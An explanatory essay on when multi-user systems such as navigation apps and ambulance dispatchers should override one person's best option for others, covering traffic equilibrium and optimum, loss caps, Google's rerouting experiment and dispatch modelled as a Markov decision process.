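# When an AI system serving many people should refuse one person's best option

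## How one assistant comes to serve people with competing requests

Many AI systems serve large numbers of people who share a resource. A navigation app guides thousands of drivers over the same roads, an ambulance service's dispatch software sends out one fleet, and a clinic's scheduling assistant fills one calendar. Requests arrive one at a time, and the system can usually give each person the option that is best for them. Sometimes, though, that option harms other users more than it benefits the person asking. Someone has to decide, normally in advance and in code, whether the system should give it anyway.

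Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) observe in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that most earlier research on fitting AI systems to human wishes assumed one person and one machine with a common goal. The title is their name for settings in which one machine assists several people. Recommendation systems and self-driving cars affect many people who want different things, so no behaviour can match everyone's preferences perfectly.

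A *principal* is a person on whose behalf the system acts. (Economists often use the word for the party that guides others' choices. In *Bayesian Exploration* (2016), the principal is the navigation service, not the driver.) The *requester* is the principal whose request the system is currently deciding, and the *operator* is the company or public body that runs the system and sets its objective. The *individually best action* is the available action that would serve the requester best if everyone else's treatment stayed the same. An *override* is when the system chooses a different action for the sake of other principals.

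The system needs an *aggregate objective* to make that choice, meaning a quantity calculated across all principals that it maximises or minimises. *Bayesian Exploration* proposes average delay as the objective for a navigation service. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2026) gives a more general version for an AI agent with several principals. The agent estimates what each principal can expect to receive over time, discounts later benefits at that person's own rate, and adds up the results. Such a sum can also give one person's gain more weight than another's.

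Systems already override drivers' best options on real roads. Google Research describes an experiment in ten large American cities in which Google Maps favoured alternative routes with similar travel times, to steer drivers away from congested roads the researchers had picked beforehand. A driver whose quickest route used one of those roads might have received a slightly slower one.

### Two roads and a hundred drivers

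An example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920 shows where the conflict comes from. A hundred drivers want to get from the same suburb to the same station. One road is wide but indirect, and always takes 60 minutes. The other is short but narrow, and each driver on it adds 0.6 minutes to everyone's trip, so it takes 6 minutes with ten drivers and 60 with all hundred.

Suppose each driver picks the quicker road. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, even when full, so everybody takes it and needs 60 minutes. If an app instead sends fifty drivers down each road, those on the wide road still need 60 minutes, those on the narrow road need 30, and the average falls to 45.

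No other split does better. With *x* drivers on the narrow road, the whole group spends 0.6*x*² + 60(100 − *x*) minutes travelling, and this total is smallest at *x* = 50, where it comes to 4,500 minutes instead of 6,000. The same answer comes from adding drivers to the narrow road one by one. The fiftieth driver to join saves 30 minutes and costs the forty-nine already there 29.4 minutes between them, so the move pays. The fifty-first saves 29.4 minutes and costs the others 30. From there on, each further driver who joins gains less and does more harm:

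| Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Average for all 100 drivers | Minutes the next driver to switch would save | Minutes the others would lose, in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 45 | 29.4 | 30 |
| 75 | 45 | 48.75 | 14.4 | 45 |
| 90 | 54 | 54.6 | 5.4 | 54 |
| 99 | 59.4 | 59.4 | 0 | 59.4 |

In the first row, a driver on the wide road asks for the fastest route, and the app withholds a saving of about 29 minutes to spare fifty other people 36 seconds each. Refusing that one driver saves the group a net 36 seconds, which is a weak reason for the operator to refuse. The case for refusing every such request is much stronger, because the other forty-nine drivers on the wide road have the same claim to an exception, and if the app grants all fifty, the group's total returns to 6,000 minutes.

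The app's objective, minimising a total, also matters. Fickinger and colleagues mention a rival objective, which judges an outcome by how the worst-off person fares. By that standard the app achieves nothing here, because somebody needs 60 minutes under every split.

### Worse off than what?

Whether the fifty drivers on the wide road lost anything depends on the baseline. A requester's *individual loss* is how much worse they fare than under a stated baseline. The *no-coordination baseline* is what they would get if the system gave every person the option best for them alone. All hundred drivers would then need 60 minutes, so the drivers on the wide road lose nothing and the others gain half an hour. The *unilateral baseline* is what the requester would get if the system gave them their best option and treated everyone else as it does now. A driver on the wide road would then be the fifty-first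 on the narrow one and arrive in 30.6 minutes, so each of the fifty loses 29.4 minutes.

So the operator can be right that the app makes nobody worse off, even though fifty users are also right that they each lost half an hour because of it. Many disputes about such systems arise because the two sides are using different baselines, often without stating them.

Traffic researchers use separate measures for two similar comparisons of travel time. *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion* (Jahn, Möhring and colleagues, 2002) defines "loaded unfairness" as a traveller's time divided by that of the fastest traveller between the same two points. "User equilibrium unfairness" is the traveller's time divided by the time the trip would take if everyone chose their route selfishly. A driver on the wide road scores 60/30, or 2, on the first measure and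 60/60, or 1, on the second.

Jahn and colleagues think drivers arguably care more about the first, since drivers typically don't know how long the trip would take in the selfish outcome. That seems right as a prediction of who will complain, but it is less convincing as a standard of fair treatment. A driver on the wide road can have the half-hour trip only if the other forty-nine stay where they are, so the app could offer it to any one of them but not to all.

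The no-coordination baseline also has a weakness, because it can make the example look more typical than it is. If the wide road takes 110 minutes instead of 60, all hundred drivers still take the narrow road without an app, and each needs 60 minutes. Total travel time is now lowest when eight of them take the wide road. Compared with having no app, the other ninety-two save 4.8 minutes each and the eight lose 50 minutes each. An operator who only minimises total travel time would send those eight the long way to save the group 41.6 minutes out of 6,000.

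*Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) shows that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, an assignment that minimises total time never scores above 2 on either measure. The eight unlucky drivers score 110/60, about 1.8, on the user equilibrium measure. This limit is higher when delay rises more steeply as a road fills up.

Su and colleagues also give a case in which spreading the burden leaves total travel time unchanged. They place two copies of the original pair of roads end to end, so each driver chooses twice. Any assignment that puts fifty drivers on each road at each stage is optimal, regardless of which drivers take which road. If the same fifty get the wide road both times, they need 120 minutes and the rest need 60. If the two groups swap halfway, everyone needs 90, and the loaded unfairness drops from 2 to 1.

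Even after the swap, each driver could save about 29 minutes by taking the narrow road at both stages. The unilateral baseline counts this saving, but loaded unfairness leaves it out because it compares a traveller only with routes that somebody is using, and after the swap nobody uses the narrow road twice. The loaded measure can therefore give a perfect fairness score even when every user has a reason to ignore the app.

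### Where the competition comes from

The two roads illustrate congestion, in which each additional user of a resource makes it slower or worse for the others. A second source of conflict is capacity that will be needed later. An ambulance that goes to a minor call now cannot go to a cardiac arrest ten minutes from now. A third is the need to learn. Cohen and Mansour (2018) point out in *Optimal Algorithm for Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Exploration* that a navigation app must occasionally send drivers down routes of uncertain speed to find out how long they take. Finally, some goods are too scarce for everyone to have. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated a clinic with a full calendar, where an urgent patient gets a place only if a routine patient gives one up.

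Giving each person a separate assistant, loyal to that person alone, may not resolve the problem of competing requests. Paliskara and colleagues tested something close to this in one of their simulations, where between four and sixteen researchers share an overnight budget of tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models. The budget cannot cover all the jobs they want done. A single agent serving everybody, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, completed work worth 64% of the best achievable value. When each researcher had their own agent, the figure was 30% if the agents could message one another and 7% if they could not.

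Selfishness explains only part of that gap, and perhaps a small part, because many of the separate agents never did anything. In teams of sixteen running on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, only 10% of the agents ever acted. Still, the experiment shows why an operator might prefer one system for everyone. Such a system can compare the jobs and put the valuable ones first, which also means refusing to run some researcher's job that night.

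### Three things that resemble an override

A system can refuse to take the action that is best for a requester for reasons unrelated to other users. We can distinguish these cases from refusals made because of other users by imagining that the requester is the system's only user. In the two-road example, a lone driver would get the narrow road and arrive in 36 seconds, so the system's only reason for refusing is the presence of other drivers.

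The need to refuse harmful requests does not disappear in this way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a company account of the document that describes how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks for help making a bomb. The model should put hard safety boundaries ahead of that user's instruction. The number of other people using the model makes no difference, and no other user is waiting for that help.

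Protecting outsiders is harder to separate from serving other users, because one decision can do both. The same account gives preventing serious harm to "users or others" as one of the company's goals, and the "others" may never have used the product. An app that keeps cars off a residential street to protect its residents is protecting outsiders, and it would have the same reason to do so if it had only one driver. Google Research reports that dispersing a small fraction of trips can raise driving speeds and cut emissions across a city. Faster roads benefit other drivers, most of whom may well use the app, while cleaner air benefits everyone. The detour counts as an override only because of the benefit to other users.

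In the third lookalike, the operator overrides a user for its own benefit. For example, an app might send a driver on a longer route because a petrol station there has paid for the traffic, which does nothing for other drivers. Fickinger and colleagues distinguish conflicts between users and a system's creator from conflicts among users, using the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. Microsoft wanted a bot that talked like a normal person, while its users wanted entertainment, so their interests conflicted with Microsoft's. The pranksters wanted offensive entertainment, which also put them in conflict with other users. Overrides are meant for conflicts among users.

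A driver sent on a detour cannot tell whether it relieves congestion or earns a commission, because the slower route looks the same either way. The one-user test can fail here too. Suppose the operator reserves the narrow road for subscribers who pay extra. With a single user the detour would disappear, as it does in a true override, and other principals do benefit from it. But the operator gives subscribers' minutes more weight because they pay, so the detour serves revenue even though the system chooses it using an aggregate objective. Classifying such a case requires knowing why the operator chose those weights.

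Public promises settle the matter less often than one might expect. OpenAI says in the same account that it intends to optimise its models' responses for user benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does users no good. That rules out the paid detour but not overrides, since "user benefit" can mean the benefit of the user who is asking or of all users together, and the two conflict when people share a road.

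An operator who wants to use overrides therefore has to answer three questions. The first is when an override is justified, given that people tend to expect an assistant to be on their side, much as a lawyer owes a client loyalty. The second is what to disclose. The operator could just publish the rule, or could also tell each of the fifty drivers on the wide road that a faster route existed and how much time they gave up. The third is how to specify the tradeoff precisely enough for a machine to follow it, and for someone outside the company to check that the detours were used to help other drivers and not the petrol station.

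## Navigation apps that send some drivers on slower routes

Traffic engineers started putting this tradeoff into equations in the 1950s, long before drivers had navigation apps. The basic ingredient is a formula for how much a road slows down as it fills. The most common one comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads, and Morandi (2021), in *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment*, gives its usual form:

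*t*(*x*) = *t*₀ × [1 + 0.15 × (*x*/*c*)⁴]

Here *t*₀ is the travel time on the empty road, *x* is the amount of traffic, and *c* is the road's capacity, which traffic can exceed, though delays climb quickly once it does.

A road that takes ten minutes to drive when empty might take 11.5 minutes at capacity. A driver who joins at that point also slows everyone else slightly, by a total of six minutes. With twice as much traffic, the trip takes 34 minutes and each driver adds 96 minutes in total to the other drivers' trips. Drivers can see their own travel time on their phones, but the delay they cause others isn't shown anywhere, and most would have little reason to act on it if it were.

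More generally, if *x* drivers use a road and each trip takes *t*(*x*), the drivers spend a total time of *x* × *t*(*x*). One more driver raises that total by *t*(*x*) + *x* × *t*′(*x*), where *t*′ is the rate at which travel time rises with traffic. The first term is the added driver's own travel time, and the second is the delay to everyone else.

### Equilibrium and optimum

In 1952 the British researcher John Wardrop stated two principles for how traffic could spread over a network. In a *user equilibrium*, all routes in use between two places take equally long and no unused route would be faster, so no driver can save time by switching. In a *system optimum*, drivers' total travel time is as low as possible.

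Each pattern is the solution to a minimisation problem. The two problems have different objectives but the same constraints. Every driver must get a route from origin to destination, and the traffic on a road must equal the sum of the traffic on all the routes that use it.

- System optimum: minimise the sum, over all roads, of *x* × *t*(*x*).
- User equilibrium: minimise the sum, over all roads, of the integral of *t* from 0 to *x*, which is the area under the road's delay curve up to its current traffic.

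The first objective is total travel time. Morandi describes the second as a mathematical construction. It doesn't measure anything that people experience, and Jalota, Solovey and colleagues (2021) note in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* that researchers have found no clear economic or behavioural meaning for it.

If a few drivers move from one route to another, the sum of the areas changes in proportion to the difference between the two routes' travel times. At the minimum, no such move lowers the sum, so Wardrop's first principle holds and nobody is on a route slower than an available alternative.

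The same test gives a different answer when applied to total travel time, because moving a driver changes the total by the difference in *t* + *x* × *t*′, the driver's own time plus the delay that driver causes others. The optimum evens out this sum across drivers, which can leave their own times far apart. Some drivers get a slow route because an extra car on the fast one would delay many others.

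A government can close the gap by charging a toll on each road equal to *x* × *t*′, the delay each driver causes. Drivers choosing their own routes then reach the optimum without anyone overriding them. Without tolls, an app can influence drivers only through its recommendations.

The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time in equilibrium divided by the total at the optimum. For the hundred drivers on two roads, it is 6,000/4,500, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that if travel times rise linearly with traffic, the ratio is at most 4/3 in a network of any size.

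The 4/3 bound has a short proof. A road carrying *x* drivers has travel time *ax* + *b*. If every road's time stayed fixed at its equilibrium value, moving drivers to the optimal routes would not lower the total, because they are all already on their fastest routes. Any saving must therefore come from the change in the roads' times. A road that carries *f* drivers in equilibrium and *x* in the optimum gets faster by *a*(*f* − *x*), which saves its users *ax*(*f* − *x*) in total. That saving is largest when *x* is half of *f*, where it equals *af*²/4, and this is at most a quarter of the time drivers spend on the road in equilibrium. So the optimum can save at most a quarter of the equilibrium total, which means the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 of the optimal total.

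Real delay curves are steeper than linear, which can make the price of anarchy larger. Suppose the narrow road's travel time rises with the fourth power of traffic but still reaches 60 minutes when all hundred drivers use it. The best split now puts 67 drivers on the narrow road, where they need 12 minutes, and 33 on the wide road, where they need 60. The price of anarchy is 2.15, and drivers on the wide road take five times as long as those on the narrow one. The price of anarchy has no upper limit if delay curves can be arbitrarily steep. However, Jahn and colleagues report from the same work by Roughgarden and Tardos that the total travel time at equilibrium never exceeds the optimal total for twice as much traffic.

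The gap between equilibrium and optimum seems to be much smaller on actual street networks. Jahn and colleagues computed both for seven test networks. Total travel time at equilibrium was about 2% above the optimum in Winnipeg, 4% in Berlin as a whole and 15% in the Berlin district of Friedrichshain. This limits the benefit an operator can claim for overriding drivers, since in most of the seven networks even perfect control of every car would save only a few percent.

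### What selfish apps do

An app that gives every driver the fastest route may not produce the equilibrium, which is a natural candidate for the no-coordination baseline. The oldest method in traffic planning, "all-or-nothing" assignment, sends everyone making the same trip along the shortest route, ignoring the congestion they will cause. An app that bases its advice on a snapshot of current traffic has a similar flaw on a smaller scale. Jahn and colleagues observe that the effect of route guidance on traffic can be ignored as long as few people use it, but with many users, the quick road fills up because the app recommended it.

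*Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) reports simulations of three cities in which the number of vehicles was fixed and the share following a navigation service's advice varied. When that share was high, traffic ended up on considerably fewer roads in all three cities, with every service tested. The small town of Leonia, New Jersey, had a similar problem in 2017, when apps sent so many drivers through its narrow streets that residents could not get out of their driveways.

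Alexandre Bayen, a traffic researcher at Berkeley, proposed in Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018) that the apps deliberately spread drivers over different routes. That would have required competing companies to work together, and the article said they were unlikely to welcome the idea. Eight years later, Google listed Bayen among its collaborators on an experiment that did something similar within a single app.

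Sending drivers away from a crowded road does not always slow them down. If an app has put more cars on the road than even selfish drivers would choose, moving some of them elsewhere can make those drivers faster too. Spreading the traffic requires some drivers to take a slower route only once that excess is gone.

### Who pays for the optimum

According to Jahn and colleagues, some guidance systems include the system optimum, but only as a measure of how good traffic could get. Designers do not consider it a realistic basis for advice because it treats some drivers too badly. Jahn and colleagues calculated that at the optimum in Neukölln, another Berlin district, 15.3% of drivers would take over 10% longer than the fastest driver on the same trip, and the worst-off 1% would take at least 55.5% longer. In Friedrichshain, the worst-off 1% would take at least 106.3% longer, or slightly more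 than twice as long.

Jahn and colleagues object mainly on practical grounds. A route guidance system can recommend a route but cannot make anyone take it, and they expect very few people to give up a short route for the good of the community. Drivers who ignore the advice go back to the fast road, and the time saving is lost. How willing drivers are to take a slower route is an empirical question, and the answer affects what an app should tell them.

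The other objection would remain even if every driver followed the app's directions. The plan with the best total can still impose a large loss on a few people, like the eight drivers sent down the 110-minute road. An operator who finds that unacceptable can keep the objective and add a *loss cap*, a hard limit on how much any one person may lose through an override.

### Limiting the detour

Jahn and colleagues built a loss cap into the routing problem. Their *constrained system optimum* still minimises total travel time, but using only routes that are not too long for the trip.

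1. Give every road a *normal length*. This can be its physical length, its travel time when empty, or any other number that stays fixed while the computer rearranges the traffic.
2. For each pair of origin and destination, find the route with the smallest normal length, *L*.
3. Choose a *tolerance factor* φ, slightly above 1. A route is *feasible* if its normal length is at most φ × *L*. With φ = 1.02, a driver may get a route up to 2% longer than the shortest.
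4. Among all ways of assigning drivers to feasible routes, pick the one with the lowest total travel time.

Without step 3, this would be the ordinary system optimum. Step 3 makes the problem considerably harder because the computer has to keep track of whole routes instead of individual roads. It starts from an assignment of drivers and calculates how much an additional car on each road would add to the total. For every trip, it then finds the feasible route that adds least and shifts some drivers onto it. It repeats this until the total is within 0.5% of the best possible. On a desktop PC of the time, the calculation with a 2% tolerance took eight seconds for Neukölln and 21 minutes for the whole of Berlin.

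The choice of normal length mattered a lot. Travel times on empty roads are easy to look up and do not depend on a traffic model, but using them in Neukölln made total travel time higher than in the selfish equilibrium for any tolerance below 40%. The rule crowded drivers onto the few routes that would be quick without traffic.

Jahn and colleagues therefore used each road's travel time in the user equilibrium. Every route that selfish drivers would take is then allowed, because these routes all tie for the shortest. Since the equilibrium itself is allowed, an exact solution can never have a higher total travel time. Drivers do not need to know the equilibrium times, which are used only to screen out bad routes.

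The Neukölln network has 1,890 junctions, 4,040 road segments and 3,166 origin-destination pairs. The demand data come from surveys of where people in Berlin were travelling. The totals below are in the study's own units. The last two columns give figures for the driver at the 99th percentile, who does worse than 99% of the others on that column's measure.

| Tolerance | Total travel time | Share of the possible saving | Longer than the fastest driver on the same trip | Longer than in equilibrium |
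|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2,903 | 0% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 2,794 | 44% | 33.2% | 8.4% |
| 2% | 2,732 | 68% | 30.4% | 7.2% |
| 5% | 2,690 | 85% | 45.0% | 9.9% |
| 10% | 2,672 | 92% | 49.3% | 12.5% |
| No cap | 2,653 | 100% | 55.5% | 19.7% |

Both percentages in the first row would be zero in a true equilibrium. They aren't zero here because the program stops at an approximate solution, so small differences elsewhere in the table mean little.

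A 2% tolerance keeps about two thirds of the possible saving and cuts the share of drivers who take over 10% longer than the fastest driver on the same trip from 15.3% to 4.5%. Around 80% of drivers arrive sooner than they would at equilibrium, where everyone drives selfishly. Only 0.3% take 10% longer than they would at equilibrium, compared with 4.6% at the unrestricted optimum.

These results assume that every driver uses the system and obeys it, and that traffic flows at a steady rate. Jahn and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is strong. Drivers who ignore the advice would presumably reduce the saving, and they could also fill the fast roads that obedient drivers left free.

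### Why the cap leaks

The table also shows that even under a 2% cap, one driver in a hundred takes at least 30.4% longer than someone else making the same trip. The cap applies to normal lengths, which the program fixes in advance, and not to the travel times that result once all the drivers have taken their routes.

The two-road example shows how large the gap can get. In equilibrium both roads take 60 minutes, so they have the same normal length and even the tightest tolerance allows drivers onto either. The constrained optimum is then the familiar split in which half the drivers need 60 minutes and the other half 30, even though nobody has taken a detour as measured by normal length. The cap does protect the eight drivers in the version where the wide road takes 110 minutes, because a route with a normal length of 110 is far from feasible when the alternative is 60.

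A cap based on equilibrium times therefore limits how much longer a driver's trip can take than it would without coordination, but only roughly, because rerouted traffic can slow down a route that was quick in equilibrium. It also doesn't limit the gaps between drivers making the same trip. In the run for the whole of Berlin with a 1% tolerance, one driver in a hundred took at least 1.9 times as long as in equilibrium, although 99% of drivers were within 13.5% of the fastest on their trip. Presumably everyone making certain trips slowed down together. Part of this may be numerical error, because the total travel time in that run was slightly higher than in equilibrium, which can't happen in an exact solution.

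Jahn and colleagues knowingly used normal length as a stand-in for actual travel time, which is difficult to control directly. They found that unfairness in normal length and unfairness in travel time tend to rise and fall together. This is a reasonable defence of the method as engineering, but a weaker one if the operator has told users that no one loses more than 2%.

### Capping the time drivers experience

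Jalota and colleagues put the limit on actual travel times. Their *β-fair system optimum* minimizes total travel time while ensuring that no driver takes more than β times as long as another driver on the same trip. With β = 1.5, the slowest driver may take up to 50% longer than the fastest.

They also interpret "the fastest" more strictly than Jahn and colleagues do. Their comparison includes any route that a driver could piece together from roads that others on the same trip are using, even if nobody drives that combination. With the two pairs of roads end to end, the stricter measure is still 2 after the drivers swap halfway, because it compares taking the narrow road twice, at 60 minutes, with taking the wide road twice, at 120 minutes, although nobody drives either route.

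The price of the more honest condition is that the problem becomes generally intractable to solve directly. Travel times depend on where all the traffic goes, and the limit on their ratio gives the set of permitted assignments an irregular shape that standard methods cannot search reliably. Jalota and colleagues get around this by dropping the condition from the calculation and blending the two classical objectives instead:

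α × (objective of the system optimum) + (1 − α) × (objective of the user equilibrium)

Setting α to 0 gives the equilibrium and setting it to 1 gives the optimum. In between, the solution is the traffic that would result if each driver minimised *t* + α × *x* × *t*′, their own travel time plus a fraction α of the delay they cause others. On the original two roads, α = 0.5 puts two thirds of the drivers on the narrow road, where the trip takes 40 minutes, while the rest need 60. The average is 46.7 minutes, less than two minutes above the optimal 45, and the slow drivers take 1.5 times as long as the fast ones, compared with twice as long at the optimum.

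To choose α, the procedure solves the blended problem for a series of values between 0 and 1, measures the unfairness of each solution, and keeps the one with the lowest total among those whose unfairness is within β. Since each blended problem has the same form as an ordinary equilibrium problem, a computer can solve it quickly.

Jalota and colleagues prove that total travel time never exceeds the equilibrium total, whatever α is. They also prove that if the delay curves are polynomials of degree *m*, any α up to (β − 1)/*m* keeps unfairness within β. In the Bureau of Public Roads formula, *m* is 4. With that formula, an operator who wants to be certain that nobody takes over 50% longer than anyone else on the same trip has to set α at or below 1/8, so that drivers count at most an eighth of the delay they cause others. A higher value would break the limit on some networks but probably not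 on most, so the procedure measures the unfairness of each solution instead of relying on this bound.

In tests on real road networks, Jalota and colleagues could halve unfairness while adding at most 2% to total travel time. Their method also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the one by Jahn and colleagues, which for some levels of unfairness produced total travel times well above the equilibrium. Similarly, in *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated centrally planned routes for the morning peak in five cities and found that giving moderate weight to the social good was enough to save significant travel time.

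In the two-road example, the last drivers moved off the narrow road each lose nearly half an hour for a tiny net gain. An operator can leave those drivers on the narrow road and lose little of the overall benefit. I think this is the strongest practical argument for loss caps in traffic, and it does not depend on any view about fairness.

However, β limits only the inequality between drivers, not how much the app slows any one of them. An assignment could slow everyone making the same trip equally and still satisfy β = 1. The guarantee about total travel time does not rule this out, because it covers the whole network rather than each trip. An operator who wants to promise that nobody will be worse off than without the app would need a separate condition.

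### Google's experiment in ten cities

Simulations assume that engineers know the delay curves and that drivers follow their assigned routes. Google tested a much simpler scheme on real traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) summarises the study, which was published in *Nature Cities*.

The researchers picked about 100 road segments in each of ten large US cities, choosing places with recurring bottlenecks or heavy peak traffic. They then added a penalty to those segments in Google Maps' routing algorithm, which tended to steer trips away from them when an alternative had a similar travel time and similar types of road. For six months, each city alternated daily between the modified algorithm and the normal one. The whole city switched at once because rerouting some drivers changes traffic for everyone else.

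The experiment changed the route of under 2% of the trips that Google observed. By the median estimate, averaged across the cities, speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2% and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1%. On all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% in the morning and afternoon peaks. In Atlanta, for example, traffic moved from the central highway to many roads around the edge of the city, each of which took on only a few more cars.

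The added penalty works like a toll that exists only inside the route calculation. Like the blended objective of Jalota and colleagues, the scheme gives some weight to the harm that drivers do to others, but it does so on only a hundred chosen segments and doesn't try to find the optimum. It is far easier to deploy because it doesn't require a model of the whole city's demand.

The requirement of a "similar" travel time also caps a driver's loss, and measures it against a different baseline from those in the academic models. The algorithm compares two routes for one driver under current traffic, holding everyone else's route fixed. This is the unilateral baseline, which matches a driver's complaint that the app had a faster route available. But the comparison uses estimated times, so a driver who gets stuck on the alternative route can still lose more than the cap allows.

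Arora and Kreidieh don't say how much time rerouted drivers lost, or how much slower a "similar" route could be. They report that travel times improved across the network, but speeds on road segments can't show whether a particular driver arrived later, because that driver could have gone faster over a longer distance.

A rough calculation shows how much time diverted drivers would have to lose for the scheme to cause a net loss. If trips take 30 minutes and run entirely on affected segments, a 0.35% rise in speed saves each driver about six seconds. If the app diverts two drivers in every hundred, the other 98 gain ten minutes between them, so the two can lose up to five minutes each before the group is worse off. Most trips use affected roads for only part of the way, which lowers the break-even point, but drivers who do not use Google Maps also gain, which raises it. Detours with similar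 travel times probably add less time than this, and some may have added none if the app had been sending too many drivers onto the targeted roads. The experiment most likely produced a net gain, but the published speeds alone do not establish it.

A limit on each trip also doesn't stop small delays from adding up. The modified algorithm treated every trip through a targeted segment the same way, so a commuter who depends on one of those roads could be rerouted twice on every treatment day. If the scheme became permanent and each of those detours added one minute, the commuter would lose over eight hours in 250 working days, even though no trip exceeded a one-minute cap. An operator could prevent this by tracking each driver's total delay and spreading detours among drivers, but it would have to store a record of everyone's journeys.

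A percentage cap raises a similar problem when trips differ in length. A 10% cap allows a loss of two minutes on a 20-minute trip and nine minutes on a 90-minute one, so people who live far from work can lose the most time. Jahn and colleagues consider it an advantage of a relative limit that it treats different trips equally. It does so only if an equal sacrifice means the same share of a trip rather than the same number of minutes, and the operator has to choose one definition before the software can enforce it.

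Arora and Kreidieh do not say whether anyone told the drivers about the experiment, before or after it, or whether the ten cities knew that Google was redistributing traffic on their streets.

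## Dispatchers that keep capacity free for people who have not called yet

Unlike a navigation app, which divides the roads among people who are all driving now, an ambulance dispatcher also has to think about people who have not called yet, because a crew that leaves for one patient is unavailable to the next. *Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, 2025) reports that, in practice, dispatchers mostly follow fixed rules, such as always sending the closest available ambulance, which researchers call the *closest-idle* rule. This rule gives each caller the fastest response available at that moment.

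The rule can go wrong when the closest ambulance is also the only one covering a busy area. Suppose ambulance X is 4 minutes from a caller and is the only cover for the busy area around its station. Ambulance Y is 7 minutes away, and nobody else is likely to need it. If the dispatcher sends Y, the caller waits 3 minutes longer. If the dispatcher sends X, there is a probability *p* that someone in the busy area calls while X is away and waits 12 minutes instead of 4. The expected extra wait from sending X is therefore 8*p* minutes. If all minutes count equally, Y is the better choice when *p* exceeds 3/8.

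*Efficiency and Fairness in Ambulance Planning* (Jagtenberg, 2016) reports that Dutch ambulances are busy for about 38 minutes per call. If calls arrive at random, *p* exceeds 3/8 when the busy area averages at least one call every 81 minutes.

Severity moves the threshold. If a minute of the present caller's time has weight *w*₁ and a minute of the next caller's has weight *w*₂, Y is better when *p* exceeds 3/8 × *w*₁/*w*₂. Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento (2026), in *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty*, count a minute of waiting four times as heavily for high-priority patients as for low-priority ones. With their weights, the example comes out as follows:

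| Present caller | Next caller | Send Y if *p* exceeds | Average time between calls at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same priority as next | Same priority as present | 37.5% | 81 minutes |
| Low priority | High priority | 9.4% | 6.4 hours |
| Low priority | Equally likely to be high or low | 15% | 3.9 hours |
| High priority | Equally likely to be high or low | 60% | 41 minutes |
| High priority | Low priority | Never | None |

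Many ambulance services judge themselves by the share of patients they reach within a time limit, and this measure changes the answer again. With a limit of 10 minutes, either ambulance reaches the caller in time, but sending X could make the next caller's ambulance late, so Y is the better choice however small *p* is. With a limit of 5 minutes, Y would be late, so the dispatcher should send X unless another call is certain to come.

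### What an idle ambulance is worth

A real dispatcher has more than two ambulances and a continuing stream of calls, so each choice also affects the third caller and the tenth. Jagtenberg, Bhulai and van der Mei (2016), in *Dynamic ambulance dispatching*, treat this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of repeated decisions in which each choice affects the situations that follow. Their model advances one minute at a time and has four parts:

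- The *state* is the location of the call that has just come in, if there is one, and whether each ambulance is idle or busy.
- An *action* is the choice of an idle ambulance. The dispatcher has to send one if any is idle.
- The *reward* is 0 if the ambulance arrives within the time limit, −1 if it arrives late, and −5 if no ambulance is idle. An operator who wants to shorten the average wait can use minus the travel time instead.
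- The *transition probabilities* give the chance of a call from each location in the next minute, and the chance that each busy crew finishes its job.

The *value function* *V*(*s*) measures how good it is to be in state *s*, counting all the rewards that the service can expect from then on. It satisfies an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

*V*(*s*) = the maximum, over all actions *a*, of [*R*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *p*ₐ(*s*, *s*′) × *V*(*s*′)]

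*R* is the immediate reward, and the sum is the average value of the possible next states *s*′, weighted by their probabilities. Sending an ambulance makes it busy in the next state, which lowers the sum by the value of keeping it idle. In the example, keeping X idle is worth 8*p* minutes and keeping Y idle is worth nothing. The total for sending X is therefore 4 + 8*p* minutes, compared with 7 for Y.

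A computer finds the values by setting them all to zero, then repeatedly applying the equation to every state. The model of the Dutch region of Utrecht, with 217 postcodes and eight ambulances, has 55,808 states, and each round took about 70 minutes. Jagtenberg stopped after 21 rounds, or roughly a day. Dispatchers would not have to wait, since they could look up the answer in a finished table. But each additional ambulance doubles the number of states, so a more realistic fleet of 19 would have 114 million.

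For larger fleets, Jagtenberg and colleagues use a shortcut that assumes every ambulance is busy for the same fraction of the time, say 30%. The first idle ambulance within reach of a neighbourhood then covers 70% of the calls expected there, a second adds 21%, and a third about 6%. Among the ambulances that can reach the caller in time, the dispatcher sends the one whose departure removes the least cover. If none can, the dispatcher applies the same rule to all idle ambulances, even if the one chosen is far away.

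### Fewer late ambulances and longer waits

Jagtenberg and colleagues tested the shortcut in a simulation of Utrecht with 19 ambulances and a call every ten minutes on average. The Dutch limit for urgent calls is 15 minutes, and they set aside three of those for answering the phone. Compared with the closest-idle rule, the shortcut cut the share of late arrivals from 5.3% to 4.3%, a relative reduction of about 18%, but it raised the mean response time by 37%, from 390 to 535 seconds.

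In a thousand calls, that means about ten fewer late ambulances and 40 more hours of waiting across all patients, or four hours for each late arrival avoided. Arriving in three minutes scores the same under the objective as arriving in eleven, and the shortcut makes some callers wait longer within that range to protect later callers.

Patients whom no ambulance can reach in time can fare badly. In the version with eight ambulances, some postcodes can be reached in time from only one station. When that station's ambulance is out, the next closest may be the last one covering the eastern side of the region. The computed policy then favours sending a crew from the west, which makes the patient wait even longer. The chosen objective does not penalise this extra wait, because the closer ambulance would also have been late.

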